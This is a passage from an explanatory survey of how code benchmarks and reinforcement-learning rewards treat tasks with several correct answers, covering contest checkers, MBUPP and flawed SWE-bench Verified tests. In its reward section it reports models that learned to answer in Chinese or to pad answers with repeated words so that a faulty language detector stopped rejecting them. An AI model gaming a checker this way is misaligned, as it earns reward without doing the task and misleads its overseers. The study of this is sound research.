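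A leads by 12 points, although the models are equally good. A third model that solves only 70% of the tasks, but whose correct answers match the reference as often as A's, would score 67.9% and also beat B. Generating more programs per task and averaging the results doesn't help, because that reduces random variation and B's disadvantage is systematic.

A model may match the reference solution because it learned from code by similar programmers, or because it saw the benchmark's solutions during training. Having seen the solutions raises its score on inexact tasks, even those it could have solved without them.

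Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes, depends partly on how much a model's programs vary. Suppose 30% of tasks are inexact, and two flawless models both score 85% at pass@1. One varies its choices, so that half of its programs match the reference on every inexact task. Five attempts nearly always include a match, and its pass@5 is 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 99.1%. The other model makes the same choice every time and matches the reference on half of the inexact tasks, so its pass@5 is still 85%. Both models solve every problem on the first attempt, so the 14-point gap doesn't mean that one solves more problems when given extra attempts.

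False acceptances can offset false rejections in a benchmark's score. If a benchmark fails 20% of correct programs and passes 20% of wrong ones, a model that writes correct programs a fraction a of the time scores 0.2 + 0.6a. At a = 0.5 the errors cancel and the score is right, but at a = 0.9 the score is only 0.74. All scores lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and a real difference of ten percentage points between two models shrinks to six. Because the two kinds of error offset each other, fixing only one can make some scores less accurate.

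### When test results are training rewards

Developers also use tests to train models, through a method called reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for a task, the tests give each one a reward, and the training procedure makes programs like the rewarded ones more likely. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) gives the usual reward for a program C and tests with inputs $I_i$ and expected outputs $O_i$:

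$$R(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(I_i) = O_i \text{ for every test} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The paper justifies testing by noting that many problems admit several correct implementations, but this formula has no room for several correct outputs.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training procedure, compares each program with the others in its group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) explains that GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each program's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four programs for the running example. Two return the first positive element, one returns the last positive element, and one wrongly returns the smallest element. Under the three equality tests from the start of the section, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The adjusted values are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training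 discourages the correct last-positive program as much as the wrong one. With the membership test, the rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the adjusted values would be about +0.58 for each correct program and −1.73 for the wrong one.

If all four programs return the last positive element, the equality check scores each of them 0. Because every score in the group is the same, the model learns nothing from the task.

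*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how wrong rewards affect a whole training run, and lists unrecognised correct solutions among their causes. In its mathematical model, the outcome depends on J, the share of correct programs that earn a reward minus the share of wrong programs that do. If J is positive, wrong programs die out. If it is zero, the model being trained makes no systematic progress, and if it is negative, wrong programs take over. Rejecting correct programs can't by itself make J negative, and it brings J to zero only if every correct program is rejected. Otherwise, the theory predicts that these rejections slow learning but don't change its end point.

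Their experiments with Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks only partly agree. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 such studies, the model reached 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. A training run has a limited length, so a delay can still reduce accuracy.

But Rad and colleagues flip rewards at random, so a correct program that fails once may pass the next time, whereas the last-positive program fails every time on an inexact task. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also tests random errors in code training, and it draws new errors whenever a task comes up again. The paper states that this does not model a checker's persistent blind spots, so it doesn't show that an imperfect verifier is good enough for inexact tasks.

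Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested persistent errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, though on arithmetic. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a deliberately faulty check. When the check rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, the models first stopped using the mark and then learned the arithmetic, ending up about as good as with a clean check. In an extreme version, the check rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then got better at the sums.

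By analogy, a model whose programs keep failing because they return the last positive number would learn to search from the front instead. It would earn more reward, though no more of its programs would be correct. If a benchmark's reference solutions also search from the front, the model's score on it would rise too, as if it had changed from model B to model A in the example above.

The analogy is limited because answering in Chinese worked for every sum. A model can learn "return the first match" as a general habit only if most references follow it. If the choice is arbitrary, such as which of several equally short routes to return, there may be no general rule to learn. Such tasks are closer to another case that Egashira and colleagues describe, in which the check rejects all answers from one domain, so the model gets no useful signal there and stops improving.

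In Rad and colleagues' theory, even with perfect rewards, training favours whichever correct solution the model already produced most often, until it crowds out the others. False rejection changes which correct solution survives, from the model's most common one to the one that matches the reference, but it may not be what makes the model's programs uniform.

### Measurements with real checkers

The best measurement of naturally occurring false rejections comes from mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected; 38.5% of them were correct. Most of these correct answers differed from the expected answer only in language, format or notation. A model trained with the false rejections learned more slowly at first and finished with a score of 51.82, compared with 54.46 when the researchers corrected them.

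*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a report on training models for mathematics and programming, describes a harsher experiment for code, in which the developers added problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose official solution failed the tests. The model stopped improving at a lower level than with clean data. They suspect that the faulty problems led it to abandon correct algorithms that it then lacked for other problems. This is weak evidence about inexact tasks because they still reward programs that match the reference, whereas perhaps no correct program can pass tests that the official solution fails.

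Wang and colleagues tested 10,166 problems from CodeContests, a large training set of contest problems, using submissions already known to be right or wrong. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least nine in ten correct submissions. Wang and colleagues mainly attribute this to test inputs that break the problem's own rules and to the lack of checkers for problems with several right answers. They then trained one 32-billion-parameter model on the original data and another on a version with both faults repaired. On LiveCodeBench, the repaired data raised the score from 0.786 to 0.812 for medium problems and from 0.329 to 0.340 for hard ones. Because they repaired both faults together, the checkers may account for little of the gain.

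More tests don't necessarily make a better training reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on 250 MBPP tasks, once with the original tests and once with about a hundred extra tests per task instead. The original tests accepted programs that the extra tests reject, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks.

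Zhang then audited all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.57% were demonstrably wrong. Some of the others were probably correct programs that failed because of faults in the extra tests, so the larger suite would have denied them a reward. The experiment used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, so it provides little evidence about longer runs or larger models.

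Developers often drop tasks that the model never solves because they give no training signal. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) shows that this accidentally removes many unfair tests, which reject correct solutions. In SWE-Gym, a training set of changes to real software projects, 74% of the never-solved tasks had an unfair test, compared with 20% of the sometimes-solved tasks. The filter discards tasks that might have been useful with better tests. It also keeps the sometimes-solved tasks, where unfair tests most strongly train a model to copy the reference solution's choices, because some programs earn a reward and others don't.

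Another option is to look for unfair tests directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using language models to judge, among other things, whether each task's tests "permit equivalent correct implementations". The models judged each criterion three times independently, and any negative judgement eliminated the task. This takes less work than writing a checker for every task, but it throws away inexact tasks that a checker could have saved.

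## How do contest and small-function benchmarks deal with several right answers?

A benchmark designer has much the same options as a developer preparing training tasks: mark against one answer and tolerate the false rejections, leave out inexact tasks, or find a way to accept every right answer. How much the choice matters depends on how common inexact tasks are. Published figures for programming contests range from 8% to 30%.

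### How common are inexact contest problems?

Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the highest figure in *CODEELO*, the paper that introduced the CodeElo benchmark. They picked 100 contest problems at random and found that 30 needed a special judge, the contest sites' term for a checker. Their example comes from Codeforces, which supplies all of CodeElo's problems. The program must overwrite one letter of a string with a copy of another, so that the letters of the result have as few distinct orderings as possible. For "abc", six answers are right, including "abb" and "aac".

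The shares are lower in the set that Dai and colleagues drew from CodeElo. Of the 408 problems they searched, 64 (15.7%) have statements that allow several answers. If answers that differ only in letter case count as the same, 31 (7.6%) remain.

Letter case explains the fall from 64 to 31, but not the gap between 30% and 15.7%, because the 64 still include the "YES" problems. At 30%, about 122 of the 408 problems would be inexact. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since finding 30 in a random sample of 100 suggests a true share between about 22% and 40%. More probably, many statements never mention their other answers. For example, a problem that asks for a shortest route has several right answers whenever two routes tie, even if the statement doesn't mention this. The two teams may also have looked at different problems, since Quan and colleagues collected problems from the whole history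 of Codeforces but tested models only on recent contests.

A third method is to compare the outputs of correct programs. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, which introduced the AlphaCode system and the CodeContests dataset, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) ran human solutions that the contest site had accepted. They classed a problem as having multiple outputs if, on any test, the solutions gave at least five different outputs, or two outputs that each came from more than one solution. About a quarter of their 117 validation problems met this criterion.

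The thresholds make sense because an accepted solution can still have a bug that shows up only on a new input. Without them, a single wrong output would look like a second right answer. But the rule misses any inexact problem on which programmers all happen to make the same choice.

| Who counted | Problems | What counted as inexact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | 100 at random | Needs a special judge | 30% |
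| Li and colleagues | 117 | Accepted solutions disagree | about 25% |
| Dai and colleagues | 408 | Statement allows several answers | 15.7% |
| Dai and colleagues | 408 | The same, ignoring letter case | 7.6% |

For marking, the relevant figure is the share of problems on which an equality check would fail a correct program. That share is probably closer to a quarter than to 7.6%, because a correct program can fail whether or not the statement warns that other answers exist. The difference has a large effect on scores. In the earlier example, a flawless model scored only 85% because 30% of the tasks were inexact. If 7.6% were inexact, it would score 96.2%.

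### Marking against one answer anyway

Li and colleagues knew which validation problems had several correct outputs, but they still marked solutions against only one, the output that most human solutions gave. Their comparison ignores letter case and white space, and it treats decimals as equal if they differ by less than 0.00001. It therefore accepts "YES" for "Yes", but it rejects "aac" when the expected output is "abb", even if both are correct.

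Requiring an exact match with the expected output is especially harsh in contest problems, because one test often contains many small cases. In the letter-copying problem, a single test can contain 500 strings, and the program has to match the expected output on all of them. A correct program that chooses among valid answers by a different rule from the majority will almost certainly fail.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their marking can underestimate a model's performance. They report that their best model solved 34.2% of held-out problems with up to ten submissions each. As an extreme case, suppose that a quarter of the problems were inexact, that the model solved these as often as the others, and that every correct solution to them was marked wrong. The true figure would then be 45.6%. The actual underestimate is probably smaller, since some programs make the majority's choice.

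They also tried accepting any output that some human solution had produced. This reduced false rejections but significantly increased false acceptances, so they went back to accepting only one answer. Buggy human solutions are a plausible cause of the false acceptances, because every wrong output they produce becomes an accepted answer.

The same lenient equality check is used both to score programs and to filter them before submission. AlphaCode generates up to a million programs for a problem and discards about 99% of them because they fail the examples in the problem statement. The filter therefore discards a correct program if it prints a different valid answer from the one in the example.

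Li and colleagues also made extra tests for CodeContests by altering existing inputs. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output for it. On an inexact problem, this rule keeps the inputs that have one right answer and those on which all 30 programmers made the same choice. Such tests reject few correct programs, but they can miss bugs that appear only on inputs with several right answers.

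### Leaving inexact problems out

In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) say that they exclude problems "that accept multiple correct answers" from the benchmark, along with others that don't suit marking by input-output examples. The version in their paper had 511 problems from three contest sites, only nine of them from Codeforces. A later release has 1,055 problems, and *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, takes its coding problems from that release.

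Leaving out problems with several right answers takes little effort and keeps the meaning of the score clear, because a program that fails an exact problem with valid tests is wrong. But the score then covers only exact problems, and the excluded ones aren't a random selection. They often ask the program to build something, such as a string, a route or an arrangement, instead of computing a number.

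CodeElo's results suggest that problems with several right answers are harder for models. OpenAI's o1-mini had a pass@1 of 26.88% over all CodeElo problems but 22.15% on those that Codeforces labels "constructive algorithms". For GPT-4o the figures were 9.3% and 6.39%. This is only weak evidence, because the labelled problems are not the same set as the inexact ones and the models date from 2024. Still, models may score slightly higher on a benchmark without inexact problems than they would on a full contest.

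Excluding inexact problems also works only if somebody notices them. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, used two filters to find them for *TestCase-Eval*, a benchmark of how well models write tests. They first removed the Codeforces problems that need a special judge. Then they ran ten correct human solutions for each remaining problem and kept the problem only if all the outputs were identical. Finally, they kept only problems with enough incorrect submissions, which left 500.

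The second filter removes a problem only if at least one of the ten solutions makes an unusual choice. If one programmer in twenty does so, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten solutions agree with the majority and the problem stays in. With 30 solutions, the number that Li and colleagues used to vet new inputs, the chance falls to about 21%. A problem that allows a rare choice can therefore pass the filter, but few correct programs will fail because of it, since few make that choice.

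One task in TestCase-Eval gives a model a faulty program and asks it to write an input that exposes the fault. The task relies on each input having only one correct output, so any other output proves the fault. If several outputs were correct, a mismatch with the expected one would prove nothing without a checker. The best model exposed 43.8% of the faults and human experts exposed 93.3%, but neither figure covers faults in programs for inexact problems, where whoever writes the test must also establish that the output is wrong and not just unusual.

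### Using the contest site's own checkers

The people who set a contest problem with several right answers also write a checker for it, but Codeforces doesn't publish these checkers or its full tests. Quan and colleagues therefore use a bot to submit each generated program to Codeforces and read the verdict. Li and colleagues had already submitted AlphaCode's programs for ten contests in this way, and Quan and colleagues turned the method into a standard benchmark, CodeElo, with 387 problems from 54 contests.

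This covers inexact problems without extra work on checkers. It also makes the comparison with people fair, since human contestants face the same tests and checkers. CodeElo reports an Elo rating, a measure of skill based on how the model would have ranked among the human entrants. Such a rating has to include every problem in a contest. If the benchmark left out the inexact ones, or marked them by equality, the model's rank would no longer match the rank a person would get with the same programs.

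The drawback is that the evaluation depends on the Codeforces website. Quan and colleagues allow eight submissions per problem, partly to avoid burdening the site, and they held back their submission software until they could ask Codeforces for permission. Nobody can repeat the evaluation offline, and if the site changes its rules or its tests, the benchmark changes too.

The site's verdict can also be wrong. Quan and colleagues describe their method as having zero false positives, meaning that no wrong program passes, but Wang and colleagues, who built CodeContests+, found a counterexample in a different Codeforces problem. One program passes all the official tests but prints 2 instead of the correct 3 on an input that their system generated. The official checkers can handle several right answers, but they can't catch a bug that none of the official inputs trigger.

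### Writing the checkers by hand

Dai and colleagues wrote a checker for each of their 31 inexact problems so that they could mark solutions without relying on Codeforces. They collected pairs of correct and incorrect submissions from a Codeforces database and confirmed that each checker distinguished between them. They use the resulting small benchmark, which anyone can run offline, to compare methods for choosing among generated programs.

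Their check would expose a checker that accepts or rejects everything. It is less likely to expose one that fails on an unusual correct answer, unless a collected submission gives that answer. The set is also so small that each problem is worth 3.2 percentage points, so a method that solves two more problems than another appears to lead by more than six points.

Dai and colleagues could handle 31 problems by hand, but a training set with thousands of inexact problems needs another approach. Wang and colleagues had a language model write the checkers for CodeContests+. The one they print in full, for a Codeforces problem about a garden, shows both what a checker does and how it can go wrong.

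The garden is a grid, and each square holds some number of flowers. A few squares contain buildings. The program has to cover squares with concrete so that all the buildings stand on concrete and one can walk between them on it, moving only between squares that share a side. It must kill as few flowers as possible, then print the number killed and a plan of the covered squares. Take this small garden, with buildings in the two top corners:

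```
1 3 1
1 1 1
3 3 3
```

Two plans achieve the smallest possible loss of five flowers. One covers the top row, which loses 1 + 3 + 1. The other covers the two top corners and the whole middle row, which loses 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. A task that asks for the total is therefore exact, but one that asks for a plan is inexact because either plan is correct.

The checker reads the garden, the reference output and the program's output. It uses only the total from the reference output, here 5, and ignores the reference plan. It then goes through these steps:

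1. Check that every line of the program's plan has the right length and contains only the two permitted symbols.
2. Add up the flowers on the covered squares and reject the output if the sum differs from the total that the program printed.
3. Compare that total with the reference total. If it is larger, reject the output. If it is smaller, stop and report a failure of the judging material.
4. Check that every building stands on concrete.
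5. Start at one building, spread to all neighbouring covered squares until no new ones turn up, and check that this reaches every building.

Both good plans pass all five steps. Suppose a program instead covers the two top corners and the bottom-left square. This costs 1 + 1 + 3, so the total is right, and both buildings stand on concrete. But no path connects the buildings, and only the last step checks for one. If the checker's author had forgotten that step, this wrong program would pass.

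The printed checker has a fault in its third step. Suppose a program covers only the two corners and prints 2, which is wrong because the buildings aren't connected. Since 2 is less than 5, the checker stops before checking the connection and reports that the judges' answer must be wrong. If the surrounding system treats every result except "accepted" as a failure, it still rejects the program, but if it discards tests that report a judging failure, this test won't catch the error. Moving the comparison to the end would fix this.

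The same step shows that a checker can still depend on the reference solution. Finding the cheapest plan is the hard part of the problem, and the checker avoids it by assuming the reference total is correct. If the reference solution had missed the cheapest plan and reported 6, a correct program that prints 5 would trigger the failure message.

### Checkers written by models

In the CodeContests+ system, the model reads the problem statement and decides whether several answers are possible. If so, it writes a new checker. Otherwise, it picks a ready-made one from a short list, which includes one that compares whole numbers, one that ignores the case of "yes" and "no", and three that compare decimals with different tolerances.

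Wang and colleagues then test the new checker on the example from the problem statement, using the example output as both the program's output and the reference answer. If the checker rejects it, the model has to try again. This catches some bad checkers, but not one that accepts everything, or one that requires the output to equal the reference, because the two are identical in this test. Wang and colleagues report that the remaining errors mostly occur on problems with several right answers, and that the checkers reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones.

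*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) puts checkers through a harder test. A model writes 40 cases for each problem, each with an input, a plausible output that may contain a mistake, the reference output and the verdict that a good checker should give. It then writes three checkers, and the system keeps the one that gets the most verdicts right. This can expose a checker that only tests for equality with the reference, if some cases contain a different right answer. But the same model writes the cases, the verdicts and the checkers, so if it misreads the problem, the same mistake may appear in all of them.

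Zhou and colleagues compared several datasets' verdicts with the official ones on 195,988 human submissions to 7,538 problems. Half of the submissions were correct.

| Tests and checkers | Agreement with official verdicts | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 46.3% | 7.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 31.6% | 8.6% |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 14.1% | 3.7% |

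False rejections are far more common than false acceptances in all three. But the figures cover test inputs and checkers together, so they don't show the accuracy of the checkers alone.

If a quarter of the problems are inexact and correct submissions are spread evenly across problems, marking by equality could reject at most 25% of correct submissions. CodeContests rejects 46.3%, so on this rough estimate at least 21 points must come from something else. Invalid inputs are the obvious candidate, because a correct program can crash or print nonsense on an input that breaks the problem's rules. Wang and colleagues checked the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% followed those rules. CodeContests+ rejects 31.6%, so by the same reasoning at least 6.6 points can't come from bad checkers.

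Zhou and colleagues got much better results on a second set of 720 recent, unfiltered Codeforces problems. With GPT-5 in place of the older model o3, AutoCode rejected 1.2% of correct programs. Even if inexact problems made up 30% of the set and accounted for all these errors, the tests would reject only about 4% of the correct programs for inexact problems. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the better model, because the second test also used programs written by language models instead of people. Still, the result suggests that a strong model can write most contest checkers well enough for marking.

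Two systems try to make the checkers more robust. *CodeHacker* (2026) has a model write a checker, then prompts the model to find cases that the checker judges wrongly. Each failure goes into the prompt for the next version. *Solvita* (2026) tells the model to verify an output independently instead of comparing it with a reference, and provides separate templates for problems with one answer and problems with several. Independent verification keeps a checker from reverting to an equality test. For a problem like the garden, though, a checker without a reference total would have to find the cheapest plan itself.

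### Accepting several forms of an answer

Descriptions of small functions often don't specify the form of the input and output, such as whether a function takes a number or a string of digits. One MBPP task asks for a function "to find sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore using regex" (a regex is a pattern for searching text). Its tests require the function to return "Found a match!" or "Not matched!", which nobody could guess from the description.

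*One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents MBUPP, a version of MBPP rebuilt to deal with tasks that have several right answers. Its authors assume that the user cares what the function does but not about details such as the order of its arguments or the type of its result. In the terms used here, the description should be unambiguous in meaning but may be inexact in form.

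The researchers first rewrote the descriptions to remove ambiguities and any demands that the tests don't check, such as "using regex". GPT-4 Turbo then produced three paraphrases of each description, and the researchers voted for the best.

Next they collected alternative sets of assertions. They had a model write programs from the description alone, and they read the programs that failed. If a program did what the description asked but used another form, they added a set of assertions for that form. They then looked for other tasks where the same change made sense. Some tasks ended up with as many as 16 sets. For the underscore task, a function may return True or False, pick out the matching strings from a list, or extract the matching part of a text.

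The program passes if it satisfies every assertion in at least one set. Write $x_{ji}$ and $y_{ji}$ for the i-th input and output in set j:

$$\text{there is a set } j \text{ such that } p(x_{ji}) = y_{ji} \text{ for every } i$$

MBUPP lets a program choose any of the listed forms but requires it to use that form in every test, a rule that no input-output relation can express. Without this rule, a function that returned the number 4 for one input and the text "11" for the next would pass, though nobody would want such a function.

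Another MBPP task asks for the decimal value of a binary number. A model might write the following:

```python
def bin_to_dec(b):
    return int(b, 2)
```

In Python, this works only if b is a string. The first set of assertions passes in the number 100, so the function crashes. The second set passes in the string "100" and expects 4, which the function returns, so the program counts as correct.

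Uniyal and colleagues tested five models, with 25 programs per task. They report the share of tasks that a model solved at least once, which is closer to pass@25 than to pass@1.

| Model | MBPP | New descriptions only | New assertions only | Both (MBUPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.88% | 65.88% | 78.54% | 88.20% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.15% | 63.52% | 74.46% | 84.55% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.09% | 66.31% | 75.11% | 83.91% |
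| Phi | 54.72% | 61.37% | 69.53% | 81.12% |
| Mistral | 41.42% | 47.00% | 54.94% | 63.95% |

The extra assertions help more than the new descriptions. The models' ranking also changes. GPT-3.5 Turbo comes first on the original tests but third on MBUPP, behind two more capable models. It evidently matched the expected forms more often than they did. Uniyal and colleagues suspect that models have seen MBPP during training, which could explain this, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

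MBPP usually prints its tests in the prompt, so a model can see that the function should return "Found a match!". Uniyal and colleagues left the tests out in all four columns, so much of the gain they report reflects how badly a model does when it has to guess the form. The gains therefore don't show how many correct programs MBPP normally rejects.

Generating more varied programs can partly make up for narrow tests. Uniyal and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo at several temperatures, a setting that controls how much its programs vary. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.8 increased the share of tasks solved by 9.7 points on MBPP but by 7.3 on MBUPP. When a task has only one set of assertions, as in MBPP, more variety helps partly because the model is more likely to produce the expected form.

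The method relies on people to decide which differences concern form and which concern meaning, and some of their decisions are doubtful. For a task that splits a string at lowercase letters, MBUPP accepts both "A", "b", "C", "d" and "A", "C" as results for "AbCd", although only the first keeps the lowercase letters, which looks like a difference in meaning. Other decisions seem too strict. When a task asks for a name in camel case, the paper counts "pythonProgram" as a model's error because the tests require "PythonProgram", though many programmers would call "pythonProgram" camel case.

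Hand-written assertions can also be wrong. For a function that detects non-prime numbers, the paper describes adding a set of assertions for programs that filter a list. The printed assertions expect [2] for the list [2] and an empty list for [35]. But 2 is prime and 35 isn't, so they reject a correct filter and accept one that returns the primes. This may be only a mistake in the paper, but if the benchmark contains the same assertions, they cause the kind of false rejection they were meant to prevent.

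Several sets work well when the answer can take only a few sensible forms, such as a number or a string. They work less well when the answer itself can vary. For "Return a positive element of a list", a designer could write one set each for the first, last, smallest and largest positive element, but a correct program that returns the second positive element whenever there is one would still fail. A single short checker would accept all of these programs.

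## What happens when the tests come from real software projects?

A checker for "Return a positive element of a list" takes a line or two of code, but nobody writes such a checker for a change to a large software project. Benchmarks built on real projects instead reuse tests that the projects' developers wrote only to confirm that one particular change worked.

### Issue, code and tests

Every SWE-bench task starts from a GitHub issue, such as a bug report. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests. The project's maintainers discuss the pull request and merge it into the code once they are satisfied.

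For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without the rest of the change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the pull request, and returns a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The patch has to pass the tests that the original change turned from failing to passing (9.1 per task on average), as well as those that already passed. The model never sees these tests. The merged code serves as the reference solution.

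The issue, the code and the tests don't form a self-contained specification, because people write them at different times and for different purposes. A user writes the issue before anyone knows what the fix will look like. Developers then discuss names, error messages and unusual cases, and put their decisions into the code and the tests without adding them to the issue. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes many faulty benchmark tasks to this process, which works for people who can ask each other questions.

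Jimenez and colleagues point out that models are free to write solutions that differ from the original pull request, but in practice those solutions must still match it in whatever the tests check. Running the tests before and after the original change confirms that this change passes, but not that another correct change would pass. In 2023 this hardly mattered, because the best model solved only 1.96% of the tasks.

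### Screening the tasks by hand

In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a problem common to many of them. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had noticed that a function accepts an option called `copy` but ignores it. A model might reasonably make the option work. The hidden test instead requires a warning that the option is deprecated, and checks the warning's wording. The developers had agreed on that wording while discussing the pull request, which the model can't read.

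Three developers rated each task for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. It reports that 38.3% of the tasks had issues flagged as "underspecified", meaning too vague for a fair test, and 61.1% had tests flagged as unfair. It dropped 68.3% of the tasks in total, so at least 31.1% must have been flagged for both (38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3).

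These shares probably overstate the problem, since one cautious developer out of the three was enough to remove a task. If each developer wrongly objected to one sound task in ten, independently of the others, the rule would remove 27.1% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepted such losses to have more confidence in the tasks that remained. It chose 500 of these roughly 540 tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

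GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original. An easier mix of tasks explains part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had removed tasks that were nearly impossible to pass.

### Tests that are too narrow or too wide

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% and progress had slowed. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow, enforcing a detail of the implementation. In 26 (18.8%), they were too wide, checking for functions the description never requested. The other seven (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

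The task pylint-4551 has a test that is too narrow. It concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user would like to see `a : String` in the diagram. The developer who fixed this wrote a new helper function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention any such function, but the test file imports it by name:

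```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

Suppose a model puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`. The diagrams come out right, but the patch fails because Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error before running any test in the file. The description is inexact about the function's name because the user has no reason to care what the function is called.

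In sympy-18199 the tests are too wide. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, it misses a root when a is a multiple of p. With a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, the answer should include 0, because 0⁵ and 289 both leave a remainder of 0. A patch that adds the missing root fixes everything described in the issue.

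The original pull request fixed two other issues and extended the function to values of p that aren't prime. With a = 1, n = 2 and p = 15, for example, the roots are 1, 4, 11 and 14. SWE-bench Verified shows the model only the issue about the missing 0, but runs the tests for all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fix the reported bug correctly and then fail the other tests.

The two faults need different repairs. For pylint-4551, a tester could check the diagrams and ignore the function's name. The extra SymPy tests may be good tests of a larger task, so loosening them wouldn't help. The benchmark's designers would have to drop them or add the other two issues to the description.

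The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI chose those tasks because a strong model often failed them, and unfair tests are one cause of failure. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a review of evidence about patches. The audit does show that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed, even if the other 362 are all sound. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

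A later study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), covered all 500 tasks. It gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged the 117 tasks (23%) for which both models predicted that some reasonable, correct patch would fail. On a separate group of tasks with known answers, the method flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. If these error rates held for the whole benchmark, the true share of unfair tasks would be about 22.5%. But the known tasks were clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline ones.

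The same data confirm how much OpenAI's choice of sample matters. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 top-scoring systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved.

### The advantage of having seen the original fix

A model that read the merged code during training may not have to guess the missing details. In the task django-14725, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on this task included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's analysis rated almost impossible.

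Memory makes less difference on a sound task, because a capable model can work out what to do from the description. Suppose two models each solve 90% of the 418 tasks that the audit didn't find flawed. On the 82 flawed tasks, the first model guesses the missing detail correctly 10% of the time, and the second remembers it 50% of the time. The first scores 76.9% overall and the second 83.4%, although the second is no better at programming.

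OpenAI tested whether models remembered the tasks by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the task's text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task after seeing only its identifier. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have leaked them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for leaks.

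The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen some of the fixes, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a model can also pass a flawed task by guessing the detail or inferring it from the surrounding code. OpenAI nevertheless stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### Adding requirements to the description

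In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to solve both problems. They chose public projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them, and bought private code from startups. They then had people expand each description into a rewritten problem statement, a list of requirements and, where relevant, an interface that names the classes and functions the tests expect. In this format, the model would be given the name `get_annotation` to implement in pylint-4551, and the import would succeed.

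The people who wrote the requirements consulted the reference solution and the tests, so they were in effect making an inexact description more exact until it matched the tests. This changes what the benchmark measures because, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, their models had to carry out a change from detailed instructions and did not have to resolve ambiguity.

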